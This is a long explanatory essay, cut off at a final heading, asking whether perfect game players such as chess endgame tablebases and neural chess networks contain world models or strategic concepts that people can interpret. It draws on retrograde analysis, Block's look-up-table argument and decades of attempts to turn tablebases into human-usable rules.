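# Do optimal game-playing systems contain interpretable world models?

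## Solved games, tablebases and what "world model" means

An endgame tablebase is a database that holds the exact result of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. A program that consults one plays those positions perfectly, never turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The database contains only positions and their results, not the ideas people use to play endgames, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

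Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted in training, also play chess and similar games very strongly. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks reach their outputs, have searched these networks for an internal "world model" of the game that a person could read. Tablebases are relevant to that search because they play perfectly and anyone can inspect their contents. How much we can conclude from them depends on what "perfect play" and "world model" mean, and people use both terms in more than one sense.

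### Games with an exact answer

Chess, checkers, Connect Four and tic-tac-toe are finite games of perfect information. Two players move in turn, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson excludes backgammon and poker from this family because dice and cards bring in random moves, and battleship because its moves are hidden. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in any such game either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

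It follows that every position has a value, which is the result the player to move will get if both sides play as well as possible. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, defines it recursively. Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the point of view of the player to move. If the game is over at position p, the rules fix the value V(p). Otherwise:

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q), over all positions q that one legal move reaches from p

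The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and the value of q to the player who has just moved is the negative of its value to the opponent. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, states that a strategy is optimal when, at every position, it selects a move that preserves the position's value for the player making the move.

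The definition guarantees that a value exists, but finding it can be hard. Game theorists grade solutions by how much people have worked out.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the value of its starting position, even if nobody can name a good move. Ferguson gives the example of Chomp, in which players take turns biting squares off a rectangular chocolate bar. Each bite removes a square and everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square at the bottom left loses. Suppose the first player bites off only the top right corner. Either this wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. But opening with that reply would also remove the corner and leave the same position, so the first player could have won by starting with it. The first player therefore has a winning move on every board larger than one square, but the proof does not show which move it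 is.

A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves the game's value from the starting position. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that each side can guarantee at least a draw. A strong solution gives the result and the best play for every position that legal moves can reach, including those reached only through blunders. Markus Böck's *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) does this for Connect Four. Of the seven opening moves, one keeps the first player's win, two allow a draw and four lose. By the twenty-third move there are more than 38 billion different positions.

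The grades matter because "plays perfectly" can mean different things. Takizawa defines a grade between weak and strong that covers only the positions that can arise while at least one player is playing optimally. In Connect Four, this set is thousands of times smaller than the set of all positions. A system could play every game perfectly from the first move and still make mistakes if started from a position that its own play would have avoided. Chess has not been solved at any grade, but an endgame tablebase is a strong solution for a small part of chess, so it covers every position in that part.

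### Working backwards on a pile of counters

Tablebases come from retrograde analysis, which computes exact results backwards from finished positions. A very small game can show the method. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Chang's *Combinatorial Game Theory* (2011) and a University of Colorado worksheet, *Game Theory* (2015), both teach the subject with this game.

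If the pile is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. Piles of 1 and 2 are won in one move, since the player can take everything. A player facing 3 must leave 2 or 1, and the opponent takes the rest, so 3 is lost in two moves (counting each player's turn as one move). A player facing 4 takes one, and a player facing 5 takes two. Both leave the opponent with 3, so these piles are won in three moves. Every move from 6 leaves 5 or 4, which the opponent wins, so 6 is lost in four moves.

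| Counters left | Result for the player to move | Moves to the end | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lost | 0 | none |
| 1 | won | 1 | take one |
| 2 | won | 1 | take two |
| 3 | lost | 2 | none |
| 4 | won | 3 | take one |
| 5 | won | 3 | take two |
| 6 | lost | 4 | none |

Ferguson describes the general procedure for games of this kind. It first labels finished positions as lost for the player to move. It then labels a position as won if some move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won one, repeating these steps until no new labels appear. In a game such as chess, finished positions can also be draws, and any position still unlabelled at the end is a draw too, because neither side can force a win from it. The same passes give the number of moves from each won or lost position to the end of the game. For a won position, this is one more than the smallest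 number among the lost positions it can reach in one move. For a lost position, it is one more than the largest number among the positions it can reach in one move, since the losing side is assumed to delay the loss as long as possible.

The lost piles are 0, 3, 6 and so on, which suggests the rule of leaving the opponent a multiple of three. In the Colorado worksheet, *Game Theory*, pupils first fill in the chart, which they can do without guessing a rule, and then guess a rule and prove it.

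Suppose one player has the chart for piles of up to 300 counters, which holds 301 results, and another has no chart and follows the rule. With piles of that size, they make the same move from every won pile. From a lost pile every move loses equally fast, but if the two also agree on what to do there, no record of their games could tell them apart, even though only the second player uses the idea "multiple of three". A difference appears only with larger piles. From 301 or 302 counters, the first player can still leave 300, which the chart lists as lost for the opponent. From 304, the winning move is to leave 303, which is not on the chart, but the rule still works.

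A program that plays from a chart of results also needs the rules of the game, because it has to try each legal move, look up the pile that results, and pick a move that leaves the opponent in a lost position. If the chart also stores the winning move for each pile, as in the last column above, the program no longer needs the rules. It is then a pure look-up policy, meaning a player that stores a separate answer for each position.

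A neural network can also be a look-up policy. Garrido Merchán points out that, for any finite set of positions, a table with one exact-match row per position is already a feed-forward neural network, and he built such networks for two chess endgames. We therefore can't tell whether a player works by a rule or by a table just from knowing that it is a neural network.

### Keeping the result and reaching it quickly

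Value-optimal play always preserves the result that the position allows. Distance-optimal play also wins in the fewest moves, or delays defeat for as long as possible. In the take-one-or-two game, the two are the same because each won pile has exactly one winning move.

Value-optimal and distance-optimal play differ in a variant that Ferguson analyses, where a player may take one, three or four counters. With three counters left, taking all three wins at once. Taking one also wins, but more slowly, because the opponent must then take one of the remaining two and the player takes the last. Both moves are value-optimal, but only taking all three is distance-optimal.

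A chess player who only makes sure each move keeps the win might never deliver checkmate, because pieces can shuffle back and forth. The player also needs some measure of progress. The reference programs that researchers use to judge play differ in whether they provide one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) checks its Connect Four agents against a solver that gives both the result and the exact distance to the end of the game, while its Hex reference gives only the result. An agent could match a result-only reference in every position and still take longer than necessary to win.

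### Three things people call a world model

"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses, and defines the term broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions. By this definition, a network that had only memorised which piles are lost would nearly qualify. Three narrower senses are more useful for games.

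A state representation is an internal encoding of the current position. In the counter game, this is the number of counters left, and in chess it is which piece stands on which square. A transition model is an internal encoding of which position follows from which move, for example that taking two from five leaves three. A strategic concept is a feature that many positions share and that helps to choose a move, such as "multiple of three" in the counter game. Chess has many, including the pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it) and the passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to promotion).

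A system can have one of these without the others. The program with the chart of results takes the pile size as its input and has the rules for trying out moves, but it has no strategic concept. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which brought the phrase back into wide use, describes how an artificial agent benefits from a representation of present and past states and a model that predicts what will happen next. Later work often concentrates on one of them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) deliberately covers only the representation of the state and leaves the effects of actions to future work.

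Their definition is worth having in full, because it shows what a careful claim needs. Split the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns an input into activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an output. Let α be the process that turns the real world into an input, and φ a simple description of the world. The activations contain a world model if some function g, from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand, recovers that description from them:

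φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, describing the world directly gives the same answer as observing it, running the network partway, and applying g to the result. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the description straight from the input, and "emergent" only if no such function could read it straight from the output. The model is "causal" if it controls some aspect of the network's output.

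A chess network that receives the board as input already has the position, so finding the position in its activations shows very little. If the network receives only a list of moves, finding the position is a meaningful result, because the network would have had to derive it from the moves.

Li and colleagues also do not infer a world model from performance. They note that a program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game. This is a choice of definition, and they acknowledge that other researchers do not share it. Their definition suits the present question because if every perfect player had a world model by definition, the question would already be answered.

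A system can also contain a feature that people can't easily read. In the variant where players take one, three or four counters, a pile is lost if its size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. A network might compute that remainder and spread it over hundreds of activations. The remainder would determine every move, but a researcher who tested only for odd and even piles would not find it. In the chart of results, by contrast, anyone can read each entry, but no entry contains a concept.

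### Networks, engines and two ways of looking inside

A policy network is a neural network that takes a position or a list of moves and outputs a score for each possible next move. The simplest way to play with one is to make the move with the highest score. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. This network maps a board position to a distribution over moves.

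An engine in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and shogi by playing against itself, has a simulator of the rules and a tree search in addition to its network. Programmers wrote the simulator, and the search uses it to try out sequences of moves and the network to evaluate them. The engine as a whole certainly has a transition model, and as Li and colleagues say of such designs, it is clear where that model is and how it got there. (MuZero, a later system, had to learn its own model of the dynamics because its designers withheld the rules.) It is an open question whether the network on its own also does something like look-ahead, which means computing future moves in order to choose the present one.

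One technique that recurs in the evidence is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar trained probes on a chess-playing network in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. If a probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

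Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers replace some of the network's activations with others, typically taken from a run on a slightly altered position, and measure how the output changes.

### The argument in steps

With these terms fixed, the challenge that tablebases pose to interpretability research can be written as a short argument.

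1. Endgame tablebases play perfectly in every position they cover.
2. Endgame tablebases hold no strategic concepts.
3. Therefore perfect play does not require strategic concepts.
4. Therefore a researcher who searches for strategic concepts inside a game-playing network may find none, however well it plays.

If tablebases are as described, the third step holds, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what perfect play must involve. The fourth step is stated only as a possibility, and how seriously to take it depends on how much a trained network resembles a table. Unlike a tablebase, a network that plays the whole of chess has no room for a separate answer to every position, and it has to produce moves in positions that were not in its training data.

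## What endgame tablebases show by playing perfectly

A chess tablebase is a set of files containing results, which a separate program turns into moves. Programmers usually make one file for each combination of pieces and each side to move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, every arrangement of the pieces within a file has its own index number, which gives the location of its entry. The file therefore doesn't need to record where the pieces stand. To find a result, the program computes the index number from the board and reads the corresponding entry.

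To choose a move, the program looks up the position that each legal move would lead to. If several moves win and the table stores distances to checkmate, it picks the one that leads to the quickest checkmate. If no move wins, it picks one that draws, and if every move loses, it picks the one that delays checkmate longest.

The computer scientist and chess master Ken Regan gives an example in *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010). White has a king, two rooks and a pawn against a king and queen, and can force mate in 56 moves. Five moves keep the win. One is the fastest, two allow Black to force White straight back to the same position, and the other two lengthen the win to 72 and 74 moves. A program whose tables store the distance to mate finds the fastest move at once. Some tables, called bitbases, leave out the distances to save memory. A program using a bitbase would rate the five moves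 as equal, and Regan points out that such programs can keep repeating the same positions.

Tablebases also do not distinguish between drawn positions. Ken Thompson built one of the first tablebases at Bell Laboratories in the early 1980s, for king and queen against king and rook. In *How God plays chess*, Frederic Friedel (2018) recalls Thompson's complaint that his program did not try to win a drawn position, and sometimes gave up its extra material because the result stayed the same. A human player would keep the queen and hope for a mistake, but the program had no basis for doing so because the table does not record which draws are hard to defend.

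### Where the rules are

A program that generates legal chess moves must contain the rules of the game, including how each piece moves, what a capture does, and when a king is in check. It also tracks where the pieces are. It therefore has a state representation and a transition model, both in source code that a programmer can read.

The program that builds the tables needs the rules too, because retrograde analysis takes back legal moves from finished positions. Thompson's program needed no instructions on how to use a queen. It generated all 1.9 million legal positions with a queen against a rook, and after half a day on a mainframe it had labeled more than 1.7 million of them with their distance from mate. The distances ran from 0 to 61, counting each player's turn as one, so the longest win takes the side with the queen 31 moves.

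The finished table consists of those numbers. A reader who sees 61 next to a position knows how far away mate is, but not whether White gets there by pinning the rook, by driving the king to the edge or in some other way.

So a tablebase and its program together play perfectly without strategic concepts, but they do have a world model, because the program models the rules. If the tablebase stored best moves instead of results, the player wouldn't need the rules, as with the chart of counters, though someone would still have needed them to compute those moves. The usual kind of tablebase gives little reason for doubt to researchers who look inside networks for the position of the pieces or the effects of moves, but it matters more to those who look for strategic concepts such as pins and passed pawns.

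A perfect player need not contain a concept even where a useful one exists, and a single example is enough to show this. The chart of counters contains no rule, although "leave a multiple of three" explains every entry in it. Similarly, the endgame authority André Chéron took seven pages of his four-volume handbook to describe how to win with queen against rook, and Thompson's program won without any of that advice. The longest tablebase wins have led people to the stronger claim that in some positions there is no concept to find.

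### Wins that last hundreds of moves

In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed the ending of king, rook and knight against king and two knights and found, surprisingly, that the side with the rook wins 78% of the positions. The longest of these wins took 243 moves to reach an ending with fewer pieces and three more to give mate. Thompson later built a 93-gigabyte table of distances to mate, and Peter Karrer found a position in it where mate takes 262 moves. The two counts differ because a defender can sometimes allow an earlier capture that leads to a slower mate.

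Regan mentions a seven-piece ending in which forcing a winning capture takes 517 moves. That position was the last left to mark, apart from mirror images, when the computation reached its 1,034th pass after months of running. A team at Lomonosov Moscow State University later found a mate in 549 moves in the ending of king, queen and pawn against king, rook, bishop and knight.

The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé, who collected these records, played through the moves and understood almost none of them. He thought a grandmaster would follow the 262-move win no better than a beginner, and compared it to receiving the meaning of life in Estonian. In the 549-move win, the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves all looked equally far from a win to him. The black king wandered between corners, edges and centre instead of being driven to the edge, and was near the middle of the board when, after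 move 508, Black suddenly could no longer avoid losing material.

In a later version of his article, ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, Friedel describes a similar test on stronger players. He visited Garry Kasparov and four leading analysts who were helping him prepare for a world championship match, and showed them two positions from the middle of a six-piece win more than 200 moves long. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one position to the other, and any slip would allow a draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible to tell.

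A single move can be just as baffling. In another six-piece position from the same article, White's only winning move is a quiet-looking rook move, after which mate takes 254 moves. Every other move allows a draw. Regan describes a position that could have arisen in the ninth game of the 2010 world championship match. Viswanathan Anand took a pawn with one of his two rooks, which gave Veselin Topalov an easy draw. If Anand had taken it with the other rook, Topalov could still have drawn, but a little inattention could have led to a position where White mates in 99 moves. The only winning move in that position is a king sidestep that gives no check and does not advance the pawn White needs to promote. Regan writes that he does not understand it.

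Later in the same line, from the position with mate in 56, White makes three rook moves, two of them checks, and returns to the identical position with Black to move. Chess players call a position *zugzwang* when having to move is a disadvantage. A player could use this concept to describe what White has achieved, but Regan has no idea why White needs it at that point, so it would not have helped him find the moves.

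Many more such positions are now available, though tables usually leave out those where a player may still castle. ChessBase reports that the 143 most important six-piece endings fit on a flash drive, and that the seven-piece tables, with some 500 trillion positions, are on remote servers. People have computed tables for only some eight-piece combinations, and Regan's figures suggest that size is the reason. In one widely used format, the tables took 7 gigabytes for up to five pieces and 1.2 terabytes for six, and he estimated 70 terabytes for seven. If the eighth piece multiplied the size by as much as the seventh, a complete set would take about 4,000 terabytes in that format, although newer formats are several times smaller.

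### Brute facts or undiscovered explanations

One response to these wins is that there is nothing in them to understand. When a knight attacks two pieces at once, the fork explains why the move is good, and the same explanation works in thousands of other positions. On this view, no such explanation exists for a move from the middle of a 549-move win. A complete check of the alternatives shows that the move is right, but that result depends on the whole tree of possible continuations. Asking for the reason would be like asking why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. Even a more intelligent player could not find a shorter explanation, because there is none.

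In an online post from the 1990s, soon after Kasparov had played a match against IBM's chess computer, Bill Dubuque wondered whether optimal play might have no themes that people could follow, only forced tactics found by deep search. If so, human strategies would be useful only against other humans.

The rules of chess determine every entry in a tablebase, just as a short definition of pi determines every digit. Regan notes that those rules fit on half a page. The entire table therefore has a short description, but using it means redoing the whole computation. People who call these wins brute facts mean that no idea would take a player from the position to the right move with much less work.

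Nobody has shown that perfect play in these endings has no explanation people could understand. There might be one that nobody has found, because very little effort has gone into looking. The programs that solved these endings computed results without looking for regularities or explaining them. Finding an explanation might take a system that is good both at chess and at judging what people can grasp. These points are reasonable, but they are not positive evidence that an explanation exists. To settle the matter for a particular ending, someone would have to find a usable rule or prove, with a formal measure of description length, that every correct rule is long.

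Another reply is that some endings may be inexplicable, but that this implies little about other subjects. People can solve endgames exhaustively because few pieces remain on the board. Someone inventing a microscope or a medicine faces choices that multiply at every step, and no computer can try them all. To succeed there, a system needs some heuristic or model for choosing which options to pursue. Dubuque made a related point about Go, where each position offers too many moves for exhaustive search.

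Go has since provided a good test of this reply. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best professionals in 2016 by using trained neural networks to decide which moves to examine, since it could not examine them all. Strong play in a large game did require something that generalises from one position to another. This alone does not show that people can interpret what such a system has learned. A heuristic that works in millions of positions must depend on some regularity, but people might have no name for that regularity and find it hard to learn.

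### Easier positions and looser standards

The record wins are also a poor sample for judging how well people understand endgames. People know about them because they are the longest. Only two of the 1.9 million queen-against-rook positions require the full 31 moves. The longest six-piece win is similarly rare, as the title of a ChessBase article notes: *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*.

Endings from real games can be much easier to understand. In *Chess Endgame News*, Guy Haworth (2013) looked up a rook ending from the fifth game of the 2013 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Anand. The Lomonosov tables give it as mate in 33, and White's only winning move is to advance a passed pawn. Beginners learn that passed pawns should advance, so a player could find this move for a textbook reason without looking anywhere near 33 moves ahead. This is a single example, though,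 and the sidestep in the Anand–Topalov analysis shows that positions close to real play can also be obscure. We can't tell from a handful of famous cases what share of endgame positions people could explain.

Experts' failures are weaker evidence than they seem that perfect play has no pattern a human could use. Friedel's test with Kasparov's team was informal. They had a few minutes to think about a single pair of positions, which he chose from the middle of an exceptionally long win. In queen against rook, experts failed at an ending that other people had found ways to win. Walter Browne, a former United States champion, failed to beat Thompson's program with the queen within 50 moves. Artur Yusupov, one of the strongest players in the world, failed to win one of the longest positions for a ten-dollar bet. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov tried together in a press room and also failed. But Chéron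 had published his method, and the fourteen-year-old Peter Leko, after losing his own attempt, worked out a winning strategy in bed that night.

Queen against rook shows that strong players can fail at an ending when they first face perfect defence, even though the ending has a method that a talented teenager can learn. It is a far smaller ending than the seven-piece ones, however, and a method for a 31-move win does not imply that there is one for a 549-move win.

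Both sides play distance-optimally in the record lines, which produces strange moves that have little to do with winning or losing. A defender playing this way will give up a queen to avoid a mate in four, even if the resulting position is hopeless and a human opponent might well have missed the mate. The attacker must always prefer a win in 56 moves to one in 72, though a person would take the slower win if it followed a familiar plan. An ending may therefore look chaotic along its shortest winning path and still have a longer one that makes sense.

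This objection has limits. The 549-move win is the shortest possible against the best defence, so any intelligible plan would need at least that many moves. Moves that are the only way to win, such as the quiet rook move and the king's sidestep, are better evidence for the brute-fact view than the length of the records, because even a player who does not care about speed has to find them.

The tables also usually ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stiller's position has no pawns and takes 243 moves to reach a smaller ending, so a player could claim a draw long before then. The World Chess Federation made exceptions to the rule after Thompson's tables revealed wins that needed longer, but Regan notes that it restored the rule in 1992 for games played at the board. Training only on games under the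 normal rules would give a network no incentive to play these wins correctly, whatever concepts it had.

### Block's machine that looks up conversations

The philosopher Ned Block similarly used an imaginary look-up table in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) to argue against the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This idea is a version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to decide whether it is a person.

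Block supposed that the test lasts a fixed time, such as an hour. Two parties can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. He imagined programmers listing every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. This machine would pass the test, but Block thought it obvious that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Any intelligence its replies display belongs to the programmers. He concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because that depends on how the system produces its behaviour.

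The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose an hour's conversation runs to 3,000 characters and that, on average, each character leaves only two sensible options for the next. The list would then contain about 2³⁰⁰⁰ conversations, a number with 904 digits, and the observable universe does not contain enough matter to store them. If every machine that could exist must use a more compact method than a list, then passing the test remains good evidence of intelligence in any machine we could meet. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were the capacity for sensible replies, then even a merely possible machine with that capacity would be intelligent.

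Both sides can be right, because Block's example counts against a definition, while the reply defends an inference from behaviour to what probably produces it. The same distinction applies to perfect play and strategic concepts, but for chess endgames with up to seven pieces the look-up table exists, so a researcher cannot dismiss a player that uses one as physically impossible. That objection still has force for the whole of chess. Thompson told Friedel that just storing the results would mean taking a planet apart.

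Tablebases also have an advantage over Block's example, because nobody has to understand their entries to build them. The people writing out Block's conversations would have to understand each one to judge whether it was sensible, so human concepts would shape every line of the list. Thompson's program only applied the rules and counted backwards from mate, and it produced winning moves that no person, including Thompson, had ever understood.

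## Attempts to turn tablebases into rules people can use

People can test whether an ending has an explanation by writing rules for playing it and checking them against the tablebase in every position. If the rules never fail, they are an explanation. Chess players and computer scientists have tried this since the 1970s, mostly on endings with three or four pieces.

### Michie's human window

Much of the early work came from Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran a machine intelligence group. Michie's *Human Window on the World* (1985) describes a 1977 meeting in Toronto where Ken Thompson presented his program for queen against rook. (Friedel's article for ChessBase dates Thompson's table to the early 1980s, which must be a few years too late.) Michie explains that Thompson built the table because nobody had a complete set of rules for the ending.

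Michie used "human window" to mean the range of methods that people can follow. A table with millions of entries is outside the window because nobody could memorise it, and so is a program that searches millions of positions before each move, because nobody could do the calculation. Rules are inside if there are few enough to remember and each takes only a little working out. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Michie treats intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond making information more accurate or easier to obtain.

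In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) called a set of rules "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and can apply it mentally to any example. He wrote that some computer programs of the time failed the first condition and almost all failed the second.

Shapiro wanted such rules for reasons that went beyond chess. In 1975 output fell sharply at the Hoogovens steel mill after it installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand how the system made decisions. They stood back and intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

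### Players who practised against the tables

Strong players can look for a method by playing against a tablebase. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, Niblett (1982) reports that two International Masters played the side with the queen against Thompson's table at a contest in Toronto, which he dates to 1978. Neither could demonstrate a win, though one of them was Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion.

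Niblett gives one reason for the masters' failure. Chess theory advised the defender to keep the rook close to the king, since a rook away from the king is easy to lose to a fork or a pin. The table's best defence separated the two pieces, which theory had taught the masters not to expect. Niblett thinks masters play by making plans and avoid positions too complicated for the plans they know. If so, theory had a gap because players had avoided these positions, and more study might fill it.

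Peter Leko seems to have worked out a method for himself overnight. According to Friedel, he demonstrated it at breakfast by playing flawlessly against the computer. Leko had found the method in his head, so it must have been short enough to remember. But Friedel does not describe it, and one demonstration cannot show that it works from every winning position. Friedel also does not mention whether Leko won in the fewest possible moves.

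Rook against knight was a harder case. Niblett built a table for it that agreed with Thompson's in every position. He had expected masters to play the ending correctly, but even they found it difficult, partly because the best defence again separates the king from its companion, here the knight. Niblett also studied how a chess expert played against the table. He concluded that masters could solve these problems if they knew more, and that an extended theory could cover the ending adequately.

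Tablebases have also helped people to write endgame theory. Thompson's table showed that two bishops generally win against a knight, if one ignores the fifty-move rule. Players had believed that the knight could hold out if the defender reached a certain position. According to the English grandmaster John Nunn (1993), a writer can use a table to correct existing theory, analyse finished games and explore an ending interactively.

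In that exploration, Nunn emphasises mutual zugzwang, a position in which each side would do better if the other had to move. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7. If it is Black's turn, the black king must step aside, White's king advances past it, and the pawn eventually promotes. If it is White's turn, Black can stay in front of the pawn and draw. A player who remembers this position can aim to reach it with the opponent to move, without memorising the thousands of positions that lead to it.

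Nunn hoped to find general rules that apply widely but not universally, and to reduce some simple positions to a form that a person might memorise. Such rules help a human player despite their exceptions, but they do not show whether anyone could write exact rules for a whole ending.

### Strategies with a proof

Exact rules are hard to write, even for endgames that beginners learn. Niblett notes that Zuidema had great difficulty in 1974 writing a correct program to checkmate a lone king with king and rook. By "correct" Niblett means value-optimal, so even a slow win counts.

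Ivan Bratko wrote a strategy for this ending in a notation called Advice Language 1. An advice table lists goals for the program to reach and conditions that must remain true on the way. For example, one goal might be to shrink the area open to the enemy king while keeping the rook safe. The program then searches for moves that achieve the goal whatever the opponent does. Niblett developed a way for a computer to check such strategies exhaustively and used it to prove that Bratko's was correct.

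Niblett describes an exact strategy for king and pawn against king that Max Bramer found in 1977. Bramer divided all the positions into classes, each meant to capture a simple textbook pattern, and ranked the classes from best to worst for White. To choose a move, the program looks only at the positions its legal moves lead to and picks the one in the highest class. If several positions tie, further measures attached to that class decide between them. Niblett calls the strategy minimax-optimal, his term for distance-optimal. Rules based on textbook patterns can therefore be both correct and fast in a very small ending.

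Niblett proved another strategy correct for the same ending. He arranged it in a hierarchy so that he could add knowledge to one part without changing the rest.

The same approach failed for rook against knight. Bratko's advice table for the side with the knight made mistakes, and Niblett showed that a second version, written in 1979, was wrong too. Niblett thought the notation could in principle express a correct strategy, but that any attempt to write one would be opaque and hard to modify. Bratko's goals were easy to read but had exceptions, and patching every exception would have made them unreadable. Niblett concluded that the ending needed a richer model.

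### Decision trees

Shapiro used Ross Quinlan's program ID3 to find the rules. ID3 learns a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions that leads to an answer, here "won" or "not won".

The researcher first chooses the questions, known as attributes. One of Shapiro's was whether White can safely capture the black rook. The program then describes each position by its result and the answers to all the questions.

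1. It takes a random sample of positions and builds a tree that classifies them correctly.
2. It tries the tree on the remaining positions.
3. It adds some of the positions that the tree gets wrong to the sample, and builds a new tree.
4. It stops when the tree makes no more mistakes.

Sometimes two positions have the same answers to every question but different results. No decision tree can then tell them apart, so the researcher has to add or change a question.

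Learning from examples usually gives no guarantee about new cases. Shapiro points out that when the examples cover every possible case, as they can in a small endgame, a decision tree learned from them is certain to be right. The tree then serves as a compact replacement for the facts.

He studied two endings. The first was king and pawn against king, with Black to move. The second was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and White's pawn on a7, one step from promotion. The table shows how far ID3 could compress each ending.

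| Ending | Legal positions | Different combinations of answers | Examples needed for a fully correct tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 83,622 | 2,412 | 304 |
| King and pawn on a7 against king and rook | 209,718 | 3,196 | 175 |

These figures understate the size of the rules, because each question is a small program that someone had to write, and some contain a good deal of chess knowledge. A person who applies the tree has to answer the same questions at the board.

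A correct tree can also be impossible to follow. ID3 chooses questions that separate the examples efficiently, and their order may not match how a person would reason. To prevent this, Shapiro had a chess expert divide each ending into named subproblems. ID3 built a small tree for each subproblem, and once the expert had approved it, the tree served as a single question in a larger tree. King and pawn against king needed five subproblems. The ending with the pawn on a7 needed nine small trees on four levels. Those nine trees dealt with ideas familiar to chess players, such as threatened mates, double attacks and skewers, in which a piece checks the king and captures what stands behind it when the king moves away.

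To see how the king-and-pawn rules work, suppose White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a4, Black has a king on g5, and Black is to move. The first subproblem is whether the pawn can promote without help, which chess players work out by counting moves. The pawn needs four moves to reach a8. The black king has five moves to get there, because Black moves first and can still capture the new queen right after the pawn promotes. A king moves one square at a time in any direction, so the number of moves it needs is the larger of the number of files and the number of ranks it must cross. From g5 to a8 it must cross six files and three ranks, so it needs six moves, which is one too many, and White wins.

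In general, if the pawn needs n moves to promote and Black is to move, a black king with a clear path catches it when

distance from the king to the promotion square ≤ n + 1

If the black king is on f5 instead, it is five moves from a8, so it catches the pawn. The next subproblem deals with pawns on the edge of the board, and one of its questions is whether the black king can get next to the pawn. It can, because White's king is too far away to interfere, so the game is a draw. A person can do all these steps mentally, and they decide a great many positions that a tablebase lists one by one.

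Shapiro obtained complete and correct trees for both endings. For king and pawn against king, chess manuals had given only vague rules, although masters find the ending almost trivial to play. For the ending with the pawn on a7, Shapiro knew of no written rules, and the masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write them because too much of the skill is unconscious. So he asked experts for examples instead of explanations. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied some of them.

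The trees give only the result, and Shapiro notes that such a tree cannot in general replace a table that also stores the length of each win. A player using one, as with a bitbase, can keep choosing winning moves without making progress. Suppose White, to move, has a king on e6 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e8. Advancing the pawn keeps the win, but so does moving the king to d6. If Black replies with the king to d8, White can return to e6, Black can return to e8, and the position repeats.

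A player could fix this with a simple extra rule, such as advancing the pawn whenever that keeps the win. This rule would ensure progress, but not the fastest mate. A tree for distance-optimal play would need more questions, because it would have to distinguish a win in 12 moves from a win in 13 even when both follow the same plan.

### Giving up the fastest win

Later researchers deliberately stopped requiring programs to win in the fewest possible moves. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) wanted a program to reach its goals as reliably as a human expert. They started from tables that give the number of moves to a win, including one for queen against rook. Their method automatically divides an ending into stages, each with its own objective, and learns a separate scoring function for each stage. A search program then uses these functions to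 choose its moves.

This comes closer to how people describe endings. A teacher might explain that White first restricts the enemy king, then drives it to the edge, and then gives mate. But a person may still find a scoring function hard to use, and must also search through possible moves.

*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko, 2010) used a tablebase to develop a strategy that people could learn for mate with bishop and knight against a lone king, which many good players find difficult. Chess manuals already taught players to drive the king to the edge and then into a corner of the same colour as the bishop's squares, since White can force mate only there. Because people had a method for this ending, it is a better test of whether researchers can recover concepts from a table than of whether perfect play always contains them.

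### Readable tactics for the whole of chess

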